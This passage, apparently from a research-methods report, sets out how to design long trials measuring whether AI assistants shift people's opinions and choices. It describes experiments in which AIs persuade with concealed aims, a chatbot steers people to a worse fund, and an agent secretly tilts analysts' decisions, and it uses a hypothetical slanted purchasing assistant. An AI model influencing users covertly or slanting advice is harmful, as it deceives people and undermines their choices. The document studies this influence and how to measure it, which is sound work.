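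*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which researchers told GPT-4 to strengthen participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration, to weaken them, or to talk about something non-political. The AI reduced people's confidence in their views, and the effect was still present up to 21 days later, but there was no evidence that it could increase confidence. Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More Than It Reinforces It* appears to describe the same experiment. It puts the loss of confidence at about 4 percentage points and reports that 1,293 people took part in both surveys.

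The lack of an increase in confidence is some evidence against the idea that an agreeable chatbot will make everyone surer of what they already think. But the conversations had only three rounds, and people who start out confident have little room to move up the scale. Researchers can reduce the second problem by asking people to defend their view, or by using a confidence scale on which few start at the top. In a trial lasting months, they should ask people how sure they are each time they ask for an opinion, and analyse confidence and opinion separately.

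*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, sorts changes in stance and confidence into five categories: users switch to the AI's side, become surer when it agrees with them, become less sure when it disagrees, stay the same, or move away from its position. Over several months, these categories mean little without a control group. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.8 between surveys, people's ratings would move up or down by about 10 points on average even if nothing influenced them. Many people would therefore seem to have switched sides or become surer by chance alone, so researchers have to check whether a category is more common in the AI group than in the control group.

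#### Opposite shifts

If supporters and opponents of a policy shift in opposite directions, the shifts can cancel out in the average. Researchers can still detect them by scoring each person's later answer in the direction of that person's initial view. If each side moves 0.034 SD away from the other, a trial scored this way needs 4,900 people per group, the same number as a trial to detect a shift shared by both sides. But if only one side moves by 0.034 SD, and researchers want to show that the two sides shifted by different amounts, they need about 19,500 people per group.

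To use this scoring, researchers have to guess who will move which way. If the direction depends on something nobody measured, they can only check whether answers are more spread out in one group than in the other. This can reveal large shifts in some people but is almost useless for small shifts. If a random half of employees moved up by 0.034 SD and the other half moved down by the same amount, the SD of the ratings would grow by less than 0.1%.

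Frantzi and colleagues found uneven shifts in a setting close to ambient influence. In one condition, they gave GPT-4o no position on feminism to defend, but people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" compared with the control group. The shift was 0.12 points larger for each point that a person initially leaned towards "too far". If 0.37 is the shift for someone in the middle of the scale, it would be about 0.7 for someone three points towards "too far" and close to zero for someone three points the other way, so the average describes neither well. The scale itself may explain part of this pattern, because people who already think feminism has not gone far enough have less room to move in that direction.

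#### A changed understanding of the question

Finally, people's answers can change because they now understand the question differently. When the employee is asked in January how good the supplier is, she thinks mainly of late deliveries. Her assistant's summaries usually start with prices, and by December she thinks mainly of those. Her rating rises from 50 to 60, although her beliefs about the deliveries and prices haven't changed. The assistant has influenced her by changing what she considers important. A company trying to correct the slant would need to know this, because it would find no errors in the assistant's statements about the supplier.

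Researchers can ask people to rate prices, deliveries and quality separately, and to say how much each one matters. If the overall rating changes while the separate ratings stay the same, people are probably weighing them differently. Researchers can also give everyone the same short description of an invented supplier and ask for a rating. If the two groups rate it differently, they are using the scale differently, and the gap in their ratings of the real supplier may have the same cause. Finally, researchers can check whether answers to the questions in an index are still related in the same way in both groups.

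In another World Bank post, McKenzie recommends adjusting for the baseline, instead of subtracting it, when the way an outcome is measured changes between surveys. This helps if the change affects everyone, as when the firm rewrites the question halfway through the year. It doesn't help if the AI has changed how its users understand the question, because the baseline survey came before the two groups began to read the question differently.

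## Detecting changes in choices

Even a precise survey of the purchasing employee's opinions may not show whether she has started buying from different suppliers, because that depends partly on how close the alternatives were. A shift of 2 points can change which supplier she chooses if she rates them 60 and 61, but a shift of 20 points probably won't if she rates them 30 and 80. Researchers who want to know about decisions therefore have to record them directly.

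### Supporting a petition and signing it

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, most participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, such as one on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The AI had instructions not to reveal this aim. A randomly chosen control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation, and could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

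The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the second experiment, they also raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

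These correlations are imprecise because there are so few versions to compare. The 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to +0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to +0.8 for the second, and chance errors in the individual effects also bias both estimates towards zero. The results for prompts that told the AI to supply facts about the issue are firmer, because they draw on thousands of people in each experiment. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts, but gained no more signatures (a rise of 12 points, compared with 13). In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for gaining signatures.

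The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so a person who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it. However, they suggest that ranking assistants by their effect on attitudes is a poor way to rank their effect on decisions. The two rankings can match, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI outperformed professional canvassers at both raising donations and changing attitudes. Its designers had told it to explain what individual donations achieve, because earlier work had found that such facts move people to act.

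Exploratory analyses by Hackenburg and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the gap. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and gained signatures mainly among people who did. The difference did not arise because supporters' ratings had little room to rise. Similarly, an assistant might prompt the purchasing employee to reorder from a supplier she already likes without raising her rating of it. But signing a petition requires little commitment, and participants decided immediately after a conversation they were paid to have. An employee has more reason to hesitate before signing a two-year contract.

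### Advice that changes spending

People's choices can also change without a change in the belief expected to drive them. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group learned the actual past inflation rate. Another talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Most people who talked with the AI asked about their household budget, and it generally advised them to cut back.

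Researchers can use the four groups to estimate how strongly expectations affect spending, with and without the AI. In a review of such trials, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024) explain that choosing at random who receives information also makes it random whose expectations change. If the information affects spending only through expectations, any resulting difference in spending is due to the change in expectations. The figures below are invented.

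| Group | Expected inflation | Planned monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | $3,000 |
| Information only | 4% | $2,960 |
| AI only | 6% | $2,940 |
| Information and AI | 4% | $2,930 |

Without the AI, information lowers expected inflation by 2 points and spending by $40, or $20 per point. With the AI, the same 2-point drop lowers spending by only $10, or $5 per point. The AI therefore weakens the link between expectations and spending. On its own, the AI also reduces spending by $60 but leaves expected inflation the same as in the control group, so a survey of inflation expectations would show no effect from the AI.

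In the actual trial, the AI changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. People probably did change some belief, such as whether cutting back was sensible, but questions about inflation would not detect that. The result is also new, and outsiders can't yet check which comparisons the researchers had planned, because the trial's public registration, Gorodnichenko and Heil's *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026), does not show the outcomes and analysis plan until the study is complete.

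Zac and Gal (2025) found in *The price of advice* that AI shopping assistants increased spending, and that differences in perceived product quality or general trust did not explain it. They attribute the increase to subtle wording and more exposure to premium brands.

People's beliefs can also change without their choices changing as expected. *Essays on Economics of Beliefs* (Galashin, 2023) describes an experiment, not involving AI, with 2,872 customers of a large bank. Researchers gave customers forecasts of inflation and exchange rates. The forecasts strongly changed expectations, but card transactions showed none of the changes in spending that standard economic models predict. Researchers who measure only beliefs could therefore miss an effect on purchases or predict one that never happens.

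### Records of real decisions

The most direct evidence comes from records that people create anyway, such as orders, contracts and hiring shortlists. For each decision, researchers need the date, the options available, the option chosen and whether the person consulted the AI. They can collect these records continuously for years without asking anyone to fill in a form.

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) used unusually complete records from an American investment platform, which linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their later trades and holdings. Adopting the assistant was associated with a shift of 7.6 percentage points towards index funds relative to individual stocks. But investors chose whether and when to use the assistant, and some may have turned to it because they had already decided to diversify.

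Many important decisions are rare. If a firm has 200 employees and each chooses a supplier twice a year, a year-long trial has only 400 decisions to analyse. Shortlists help because they also show which suppliers came close. But more frequent purchases are not always easier to study. In *How Does Consumption Respond to News about Inflation?* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2023), a trial with Dutch households, lower inflation expectations clearly increased spending on durable goods, while the estimate for everyday spending was imprecise.

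The available options also change. A supplier may raise its prices or run out of stock halfway through the trial. The comparison between randomised groups remains fair, but choices in March become hard to compare with choices in October. Researchers should record every supplier that could have filled the order, including any the assistant left out. In hiring, they need the full list of applicants as well as the shortlist the AI helped to write.

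Recording people's plans before they make decisions can show at what stage an effect arises. Coibion (2025) describes economic trials in which researchers ask about expectations and planned decisions, give some people information, ask about expectations again and then follow what people do. In one such project, researchers surveyed about 20,000 people per wave from a panel of American households that record their shopping. In an AI trial, if employees changed their plans but not their orders, a contract or a manager might have prevented them from switching.

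### Standard tasks and real money

A repeated choice task lets researchers control the options. Every month, employees might choose between two invented suppliers in each of 20 pairs, with price, delivery time and location varied at random. If they choose the cheaper supplier in each pair 60% of the time, a lower price gives a 20-point advantage (60% against 40%). Random variation ensures that cheaper suppliers are no slower on average, so the advantage comes from price alone. If the control group still chooses the cheaper supplier 60% of the time in December but the assistant group now does so 64% of the time, the assistant has raised the advantage from 20 points to 28.

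Practice can distort the results of these tasks. By the sixth month, people may save time by always picking the cheapest supplier, which they wouldn't do with a real contract. The control group shows how practice changes answers without the assistant, but not whether the assistant alters the effect of practice. To check this, researchers can randomly assign some people in each group to do the task only in the final month. If the assistant's effect is about the same for them as for everyone else, practice is unlikely to explain it. The choices are still hypothetical, and tasks with invented suppliers can't detect a change in attitude towards a particular real one.

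Small decisions with real money give people a reason to take the task seriously. The researchers might offer the employee a choice between a £10 voucher from the supplier's shop and a varying amount of cash, and record the amount at which she switches to cash. If that amount rises from £6 to £7 over the year, she values the voucher more. The researchers can repeat this every month, but she may settle into a habit or run out of things to buy. Paying out only one randomly chosen decision at the end makes her less likely to run out of things to buy, because she receives at most one voucher.

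The stakes also have to be large enough to matter. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a bonus of £0.50 to £4 and let them donate any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. The AI conversation raised donations by £0.08, or by £0.12 when the bonus was at least £2. People could also raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times. The AI conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. A task that produces a clear effect for one cause may be a poor measure for another.

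### How many decisions a trial needs

Small effects on choices need very large samples. Suppose the control group chooses supplier A in 50% of decisions and the assistant group in 51%, a difference as large as the one Kalla's covert chatbot produced on a yes-or-no question. By the same reasoning as for attitudes, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49)/0.01² ≈ 39,200

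independent decisions in each group. An effect of 12.8 points, like the one on petition signing, needs at most about 240. The firm with 400 supplier decisions a year, 200 in each group, could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points.

Asking 1,960 people to make 20 decisions each would also produce 39,200 decisions, but these would not be independent. Someone who likes supplier A will choose it again and again, so her twentieth choice adds less information than the first choice of a new participant. If c is the correlation between any two decisions by the same person and each person makes m decisions, the number of people needed per group is

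39,200 × (c + (1 − c)/m).

The table assumes that c is 0.2. In the last column, everyone also makes the same number of decisions before the trial, and researchers adjust for them.

| Decisions per person | People per group, no baseline | People per group, with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,200 | 37,600 |
| 5 | 14,100 | 9,800 |
| 20 | 9,400 | 2,900 |
| 50 | 8,500 | 1,200 |

Without a baseline, a study needs at least 7,840 people per group however many decisions each person makes, because more decisions don't remove lasting differences between people. A baseline can remove most of those differences, but only if people's preferences are otherwise stable. If preferences drift during the year, the figures in the last column are too optimistic.

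### Changed preferences or reliance on the AI

Suppose the trial finds that employees with a slanted assistant choose supplier A more often. They may have come to prefer it, or they may just be accepting whatever the assistant suggests. Correcting the assistant will change their next decisions if they are only accepting suggestions, but the effect will continue if their preferences have changed.

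Researchers can distinguish these explanations by including decisions made without the AI. They should select these decisions at random, because employees who decide for themselves when to use the assistant might use it mainly for difficult choices. Suppose the shares choosing supplier A are as follows.

| | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted assistant group | 58% | 53% |
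| Unmodified assistant group | 50% | 50% |

The slant raises the share by 8 points when the assistant is available and by 3 points when it is not. So about 3 points have carried over into the decisions employees make on their own, and the other 5 depend on the assistant being available. Detecting the 3-point effect would take about 4,350 independent decisions per group, all made without the assistant, which is many more than the 8-point effect requires.

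The 3 points need not reflect a changed preference. An employee may remember last week's suggestion and follow it again, or she may have learned something true about the supplier's prices. Testing her with invented suppliers can help distinguish these explanations. If she now favours any supplier that resembles A, she probably gives more weight to the features they share. If she favours only A, her beliefs about that company may have changed. Repeating the decisions a month after she stops using the assistant would show whether the effect lasts.

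Reliance can also grow while preferences stay the same. To measure it, researchers can have the assistant suggest A in a random half of otherwise identical tasks and B in the other half. If employees choose A 60% of the time when it suggests A and 40% when it suggests B, the suggestion moves their choices by 20 points. If this gap widens to 30 points by December while their decisions without the assistant stay the same, they have become more willing to follow its suggestions, but their preference between the suppliers has not changed.

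Reliance is easier to recognise when one option is objectively better. *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (Evidence Investor, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every outcome. The share choosing the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse one, and telling people about the bank's financial interest made no difference. These figures come from an investment commentary site and need checking against the original study. If they are right, a change in taste probably doesn't explain the drop, because nobody who understood the choice would have a financial reason to prefer the worse fund.

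## Dropout, awareness and pre-registration over several months

Over several months, many participants stop answering surveys and choice tasks. Attrition, the loss of participants between the first and last measurement, always makes a trial less precise. It can also produce a false effect or hide a real one.

Suppose the purchasing firm gives 1,000 employees a slanted assistant and 1,000 an unmodified one, and the slant changes nobody's opinion of the supplier. In each group, 800 employees rate the supplier 62 on average and 200 critics rate it 52, for an overall average of 60. In the slanted group, 100 critics get tired of the assistant praising the supplier and leave the trial. The remaining 900 employees average 60.9. The trial then shows a false effect of 0.9 points (0.044 SD if ratings have an SD of 20), which is larger than the 0.034 SD that Kalla found after eight weeks of covert argument.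 If the 100 critics had left the control group instead, the dropout would have hidden a true effect of 0.9 points.

In any group, the average among people who stay differs from the average for everyone by

share who left × (average of those who stayed − average of those who left).

Here the distortion is 0.10 × (60.9 − 52) = 0.9 points. Researchers know the share who left, but they can't know how those people would have answered in December. The distortions cancel if both groups lose the same share of the same kind of people. Equal dropout rates alone don't guarantee this, because the slanted group could lose 100 critics while the control group loses 100 admirers, and the distortions would then add up.

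### Why the groups lose different people

A group's dropout rate depends partly on what its members have to do. In the seven-day study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), 23% of the people assigned to talk to an AI companion dropped out, compared with 14% of a control group that only answered questions. The control group probably lost fewer people because its task took less time and effort, according to the paper.

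In the two-week deactivation trial of Zhao and colleagues, dropout was lower in the group that gave up AI for longer. In the 14-day group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the one-day group. Money may explain the gap. Both groups could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but the bonus for staying off AI was $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group.

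Technical faults can also make people drop out. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 8 of the 26 dropouts left after their first request to the AI failed. Excluding those 8, attrition was still 3.7% in one AI condition and about 1% in the other two conditions. In a longer trial, if an altered assistant crashes more often than the unmodified one, more people could leave it for reasons unrelated to its slant.

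Dropout can be low even over several weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 89% of 2,028 British adults completed a four-week trial with 21 sessions. A firm also loses participants when employees change jobs during the year, but its purchasing records cover everyone who still works there, including those who ignore the surveys.

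### How far could dropout distort the result?

To handle the missing answers, Zhao and colleagues assumed that, given the information they had recorded, people who left would have answered like people who stayed. As a check, they also gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts, and the results were similar. These methods can correct for recorded differences, such as loneliness at the start, but not for causes that no survey captured, such as a bad week that led someone to quit.

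The economist David Lee proposed a more cautious method in 2009. Researchers calculate how large and how small the effect could be, depending on who left, instead of predicting the missing answers. The calculation's one assumption is that being in the group with less dropout never causes anyone to leave. In the deactivation trial, this means everyone who finished in the one-day group would also have finished in the 14-day group.

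If that is true, the 14-day group's finishers include some extra people who would have dropped out had they been in the one-day group. Their share is

(0.859 − 0.743)/0.859 ≈ 13.6%,

or about 36 of the 263 finishers. Nobody knows which 36. Researchers therefore remove the 36 loneliest people from the 14-day group and compare the rest with the one-day group, then put them back, remove the 36 least lonely and compare again. The two results are Lee's bounds. Apart from chance error, the true effect on people who would have finished in either group lies between them.

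If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing the top or bottom 13.6% moves the average by about 0.25 SD. In the trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness by an estimated 0.10 SD, so the bounds run from a reduction of about 0.35 SD to an increase of about 0.15 SD. These bounds are rough, partly because the 0.10 SD estimate combines several surveys from the two weeks, while the dropout figures come from the last one. But the unequal dropout could, in principle, account for the whole effect.

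If the people who left differed from those who stayed by the same amount in both groups, they would have to be almost 0.9 SD less lonely to produce the 0.10 SD result by themselves, which seems implausible. If lonelier people were more likely to leave both groups, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. But smaller differences are enough if they run in opposite directions. For example, dropout could explain the result if people who left the 14-day group were 0.35 SD lonelier than those who finished it, and people who left the one-day group were 0.2 SD less lonely than those who finished that one. Perhaps some people quit the longer abstention because it made them miserable, while people with busy social lives lost interest in the short one.

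This example also casts doubt on Lee's assumption. Someone who couldn't bear two weeks without AI might have finished the one-day version. If many people were like this, the true effect could lie outside the bounds.

#### Narrowing the bounds with earlier answers

Baseline data can narrow the bounds. Researchers predict each person's final answer from their first answer, then trim the people whose final answers were furthest above or below the prediction. If first and final answers correlate at 0.8, the SD of the prediction errors is 0.6 times that of the answers. Trimming 13.6% then moves the average by 0.15 SD instead of 0.25, and the bounds in the deactivation example shrink to a range from a 0.25 SD reduction to a 0.05 SD increase.

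Researchers can also divide participants by something recorded before the trial, such as their initial loneliness, and trim within each category. If dropout rates in the loneliest category were almost equal between the trial groups, researchers no longer have to allow for all 36 extra finishers coming from that category.

The table shows how far each bound lies from the estimate, assuming that 90% of the fuller group completes the trial.

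| Gap in completion between groups | Without baseline | With a baseline correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.03 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 2 points | 0.05 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 5 points | 0.12 SD | 0.07 SD |
| 10 points | 0.21 SD | 0.13 SD |

For an effect as small as Kalla's, a difference in dropout of two or three points between the groups is enough to make the bounds include zero, even with a good baseline. Adding participants doesn't narrow the bounds, because their width depends on that difference. Researchers who want to detect small effects may do better to spend money on reminders and equal pay for both groups than on recruiting more people.

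Large effects hold up much better when dropout differs between conditions. It did in two of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but overall dropout was only about 5%, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed above zero at the lower bound. Dropout was more uneven in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). In one experiment, 32 people left the group in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory, 3 left the group that had an irrelevant conversation, and nobody left the group that read a list of information. Even so, the bounds excluded zero for every effect that was significant in the main analysis, although some of the confidence intervals around those bounds reached zero.

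The main analysis of that experiment treated dropouts as if their opinions had not changed. This is cautious for a single conversation but works badly over a year, because an employee's rating from January is a poor guess at what she would have said in December.

### When the questions change the answers

Even one baseline survey can draw attention to a topic. Employees who stay in the trial answer questions about it every month, which draws their attention to it repeatedly and could make the slant more effective. They might also keep repeating their previous rating, which would hide a real change, or eventually click through without reading.

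Comparing the slanted and unmodified groups can't reveal any of this if everyone answers every survey, so researchers need some people in each group to answer the supplier questions only at the end. The ratings below are invented.

| | Surveyed every month | Surveyed only in December |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted assistant | 64 | 61 |
| Unmodified assistant | 61 | 60 |

The slant appears to raise ratings by 3 points among employees surveyed every month. It raises ratings by 1 point among those who answered only in December, which is a better estimate of its effect in a workplace without surveys. The monthly surveys also raised ratings by 1 point among people with the unmodified assistant, perhaps because the questions reminded them of the supplier's name.

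This check is imprecise. Even with 1,000 people in each of the four cells and a baseline correlation of 0.8 for those surveyed monthly, the margin of error for the difference between the two effects is about 2 points. The trial would barely detect that monthly surveys had tripled the effect, and it could easily miss a smaller distortion.

To measure the effect of repeated questions, a study should randomly choose which participants answer only at the end and keep everything else the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* compares the four-week trial with a separate trial of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once in the month. The comparison is useful for studying repeated conversations, but it can't isolate the effect of repeated questions, because the number of conversations also differed.

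### When people know what the AI is for

A consent form can influence participants too, if it tells them the study is about whether an AI changes their opinions. In three papers from 2026, researchers tested what happens when people learn about an AI's aims or biases before it tries to persuade them.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy. A third received no disclosure, a third saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim.

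In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Some participants first received a short lesson on how chatbots can mislead, which explained that developers or users can prompt a model to persuade and that the model may present information selectively. All participants then discussed housing or another political topic with an AI that tried to change their views.

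*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about political bias on 2,144 Americans selected for holding an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT argued against the belief, some participants read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, in some cases with a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

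| What people learned beforehand | Persuasive effect compared with no warning |
|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | About the same (13.1 points against 12.6) |
| The AI's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | About half (6.3 points) |
| AI can have instructions to persuade and may select its facts (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% smaller |
| AI may have biases of some kind (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | No detectable difference |
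| The AI favours the opposing party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23% to 28% smaller |

The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. In all three of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. The warnings that worked gave people a reason to suspect a motive or a particular slant. Orchinik and Rand found that also naming the direction in which the AI would argue gave no detectable protection beyond that of the general warning. Their figure of 48% may also be too low, because the AI usually argued against people's initial views. Some of the movement they counted as persuasion was therefore probably extreme answers drifting towards the middle, which no warning would prevent.

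These results seem to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, where warnings before or after the writing task made no difference. Warnings may work only when people have an argument to resist. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase has no argument to answer, and the finished sentence feels like her own. If so, a warning will weaken overt persuasion more than ambient influence. An experiment could test this by giving the same warning in a conversation and in a writing tool.

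In a long trial, a frank consent form may act like Orchinik and Rand's warning and put participants on their guard. Both groups read the form, so the comparison between them remains fair, but it measures the assistant's influence on people who have been warned. Suppose a slant would shift ordinary users by 0.068 SD and a warning halves this to 0.034. With a baseline correlation of 0.8, researchers would need about 4,900 people per group to detect the effect, instead of 1,200. The trial would also underestimate the influence on people outside it. The protection may wear off, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest, since people could get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly. The measured effect would then grow over the months even if the assistant's influence on unwarned users stayed constant.

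Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Asking earlier would alert them. The answers need careful handling because participants can misremember what they saw. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one. Researchers also shouldn't exclude everyone who guessed correctly. People with the slanted assistant have more chance to notice something odd, so excluding correct guessers would remove different kinds of people from the two groups, just as unequal dropout does.

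### Other AI tools

People in a months-long trial will probably also use AI systems that the researchers don't control. Suppose the purchasing employee asks a chatbot on her own phone half her questions about the supplier. The slanted assistant then answers only the other half, and its effect on her may be about half as large. In a trial that compares AI with no AI, private use in the control group also reduces the difference between the groups.

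Blocking software only partly enforces abstention. Zhao and colleagues could block assistants only in participants' Chrome browsers. They could also detect ChatGPT messages sent from other devices, but they had to rely on participants' reports for other assistants used on phones. Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group abstained as assigned.

In most workplaces it is more realistic to record other AI use than to prevent it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), participants assigned to one of four AI products reported how often and for how long they used that product and any others. An intention-to-treat comparison still includes people who used other tools. If the slanted assistant irritates critics of the supplier and they switch to another chatbot, removing them would make the slant look more persuasive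 than it was.

### Consent in a covert trial

If telling people about a slant changes its effect, researchers have a scientific reason to hide it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes an experiment that would have been hard to run openly. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical decisions and for the final recommendation.

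Participants went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance would give 50%. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Interviews about the AI's influence would therefore have missed most of it. This also makes the ethical problem more serious, because people can't object to or correct for an influence they don't notice.

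Participants can agree to take part without learning every detail. The consent form might say that the study compares versions of an assistant, some of which may present information differently, and that the researchers will explain the differences at the end. This is less specific than a warning about suppliers, though it may still make some people suspicious. Researchers who secretly experimented on users of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView didn't ask for even this much consent, and they gave up their plan to publish after protests.

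At the end of the trial, researchers debrief participants, telling them which version they had, how it was slanted and which of their decisions it might have affected. Because this warns participants about the slant, researchers who want to know whether an effect lasts a month after people stop using the assistant have to postpone the debriefing for that month. Participants may go on making decisions influenced by the slant during that time. If participants are allowed to withdraw their data after the debriefing, the trial can also have a second round of attrition, probably heavier in the slanted group.

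A slanted assistant in a real purchasing department can also harm suppliers, who never agreed to take part. If a supplier loses a contract because of the experiment, debriefing the employees will not get it back. Herdağdelen and colleagues reduced this kind of risk by making the agent favour only options that a competent analyst could defend. A firm could limit the slant to invented suppliers. Better still, if an audit finds that its current assistant already favours one supplier, the firm could correct the slant for a random half of employees and leave the assistant unchanged for the rest. The trial would then measure the influence of an existing bias without introducing a new one, although the firm should not leave a known bias in place for long.

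Unlike paid volunteers, employees also have reasons to hide their opinions. The purchasing employee may worry that her manager will see her ratings of the supplier or read her conversations with the assistant. She might then give the answer she thinks the firm wants, or ask awkward questions elsewhere. If critics of the supplier are the most worried, they are also the most likely to refuse to take part. If the study records conversations only in the assistant group, fear could affect the two groups differently, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

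An outside university could hold the data and give the firm only averages for large groups. The researchers can use a code that the firm never sees to link each employee's surveys, and record both groups' conversations under the same rules. Employees must be able to refuse without penalty, which is hard to guarantee if a manager can see who has signed up.

### What to decide before the trial

A year of monthly surveys and purchase records gives researchers hundreds of possible comparisons. They could look at the supplier's prices or its reliability, at June or December, at heavy users or new employees. Suppose a trial tests six unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the assistant has no effect on any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

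1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

So about one such trial in four would report an effect that isn't there. The risk is lower when outcomes are closely related, because false positives then tend to occur in the same trials.

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. Readers can then tell a planned test from one the researchers chose because it worked. For the purchasing firm, the plan might look like this.

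| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Average of five questions about the supplier, each from 0 to 100 |
| Measurement dates | January and December for the main result; other months only for the trend |
| Comparison | Slanted against unmodified assistant, everyone as assigned, adjusted for January's answer |
| Smallest effect of interest | 1 point (0.05 SD) |
| Dropout rule | Report Lee's bounds beside the main result, whatever the gap in completion |
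| Stopping rule | No comparison of opinions before December; an independent monitor may stop the trial to prevent harm |
| Model update | Move both groups to the new version on the same day, test the slant again, keep all the data |

If the researchers need several main outcomes, they can demand stronger evidence for each. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false alarm within a set of tests to 5%. With six tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.8%. If it passes, the next smallest has to be below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails.

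Whether a result is significant can depend on which tests researchers group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Zhao and colleagues had three kinds of primary outcome: loneliness, emotional state and general well-being. They pre-registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis, so its p-value of 0.028 counted as significant without correction. Under Holm's correction for three tests, it would have needed to be below 0.017. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who knows about both will be more cautious about the result.

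Zhao and colleagues also changed the main analysis. The registered plan compared the first survey with the last, but the published model uses all the surveys and adjusts for age and other characteristics. They list these changes and report that a weighted version of the original comparison gave similar results. Because the plan was registered, people outside the team could know that the analysis had changed and needed checking.

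The stopping rule prevents another source of false alarms. Suppose researchers recruit people in five equal batches, test the results after each batch and stop as soon as the difference is significant. If there is no effect, they will still get a significant result about 14% of the time. A firm with a live dashboard of survey results is especially likely to do this without noticing, since someone will check it every month and respond when the groups appear to differ. If interim tests are necessary, the plan should set a stricter threshold for each one.

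Few trials of AI can avoid a model update, because companies replace models within months. If both groups change version on the same day, the comparison remains fair, but the slant may strengthen, weaken or disappear. Researchers should therefore ask the assistant the same set of questions about the supplier before and after every update. They should also state in advance whether the main result covers the whole year or only the time before the update. Otherwise they could choose whichever period gives the more interesting result.

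### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the trial was too small. To show that any influence is negligible, researchers use an equivalence test. They fix the smallest effect of interest in advance and test whether the data rule out effects at least that large. This takes two tests at the 5% level, one for positive effects and one for negative effects. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive values of the smallest effect of interest.

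Suppose Kalla's estimate of 0.034 SD has a standard error of 0.026 SD, the illustrative figure used earlier for a trial of about that size. The 90% interval is

0.034 ± 1.645 × 0.026, or −0.009 to 0.077 SD.

If the smallest effect of interest is 0.10 SD, the whole interval lies within the limits, and the trial shows that covert argument had too little effect to matter. If it is 0.05 SD, the interval extends beyond the upper limit, and the trial shows neither that there is an effect nor that any effect is negligible. Because the choice of limit can change the conclusion, researchers have to make it before they see the estimate.

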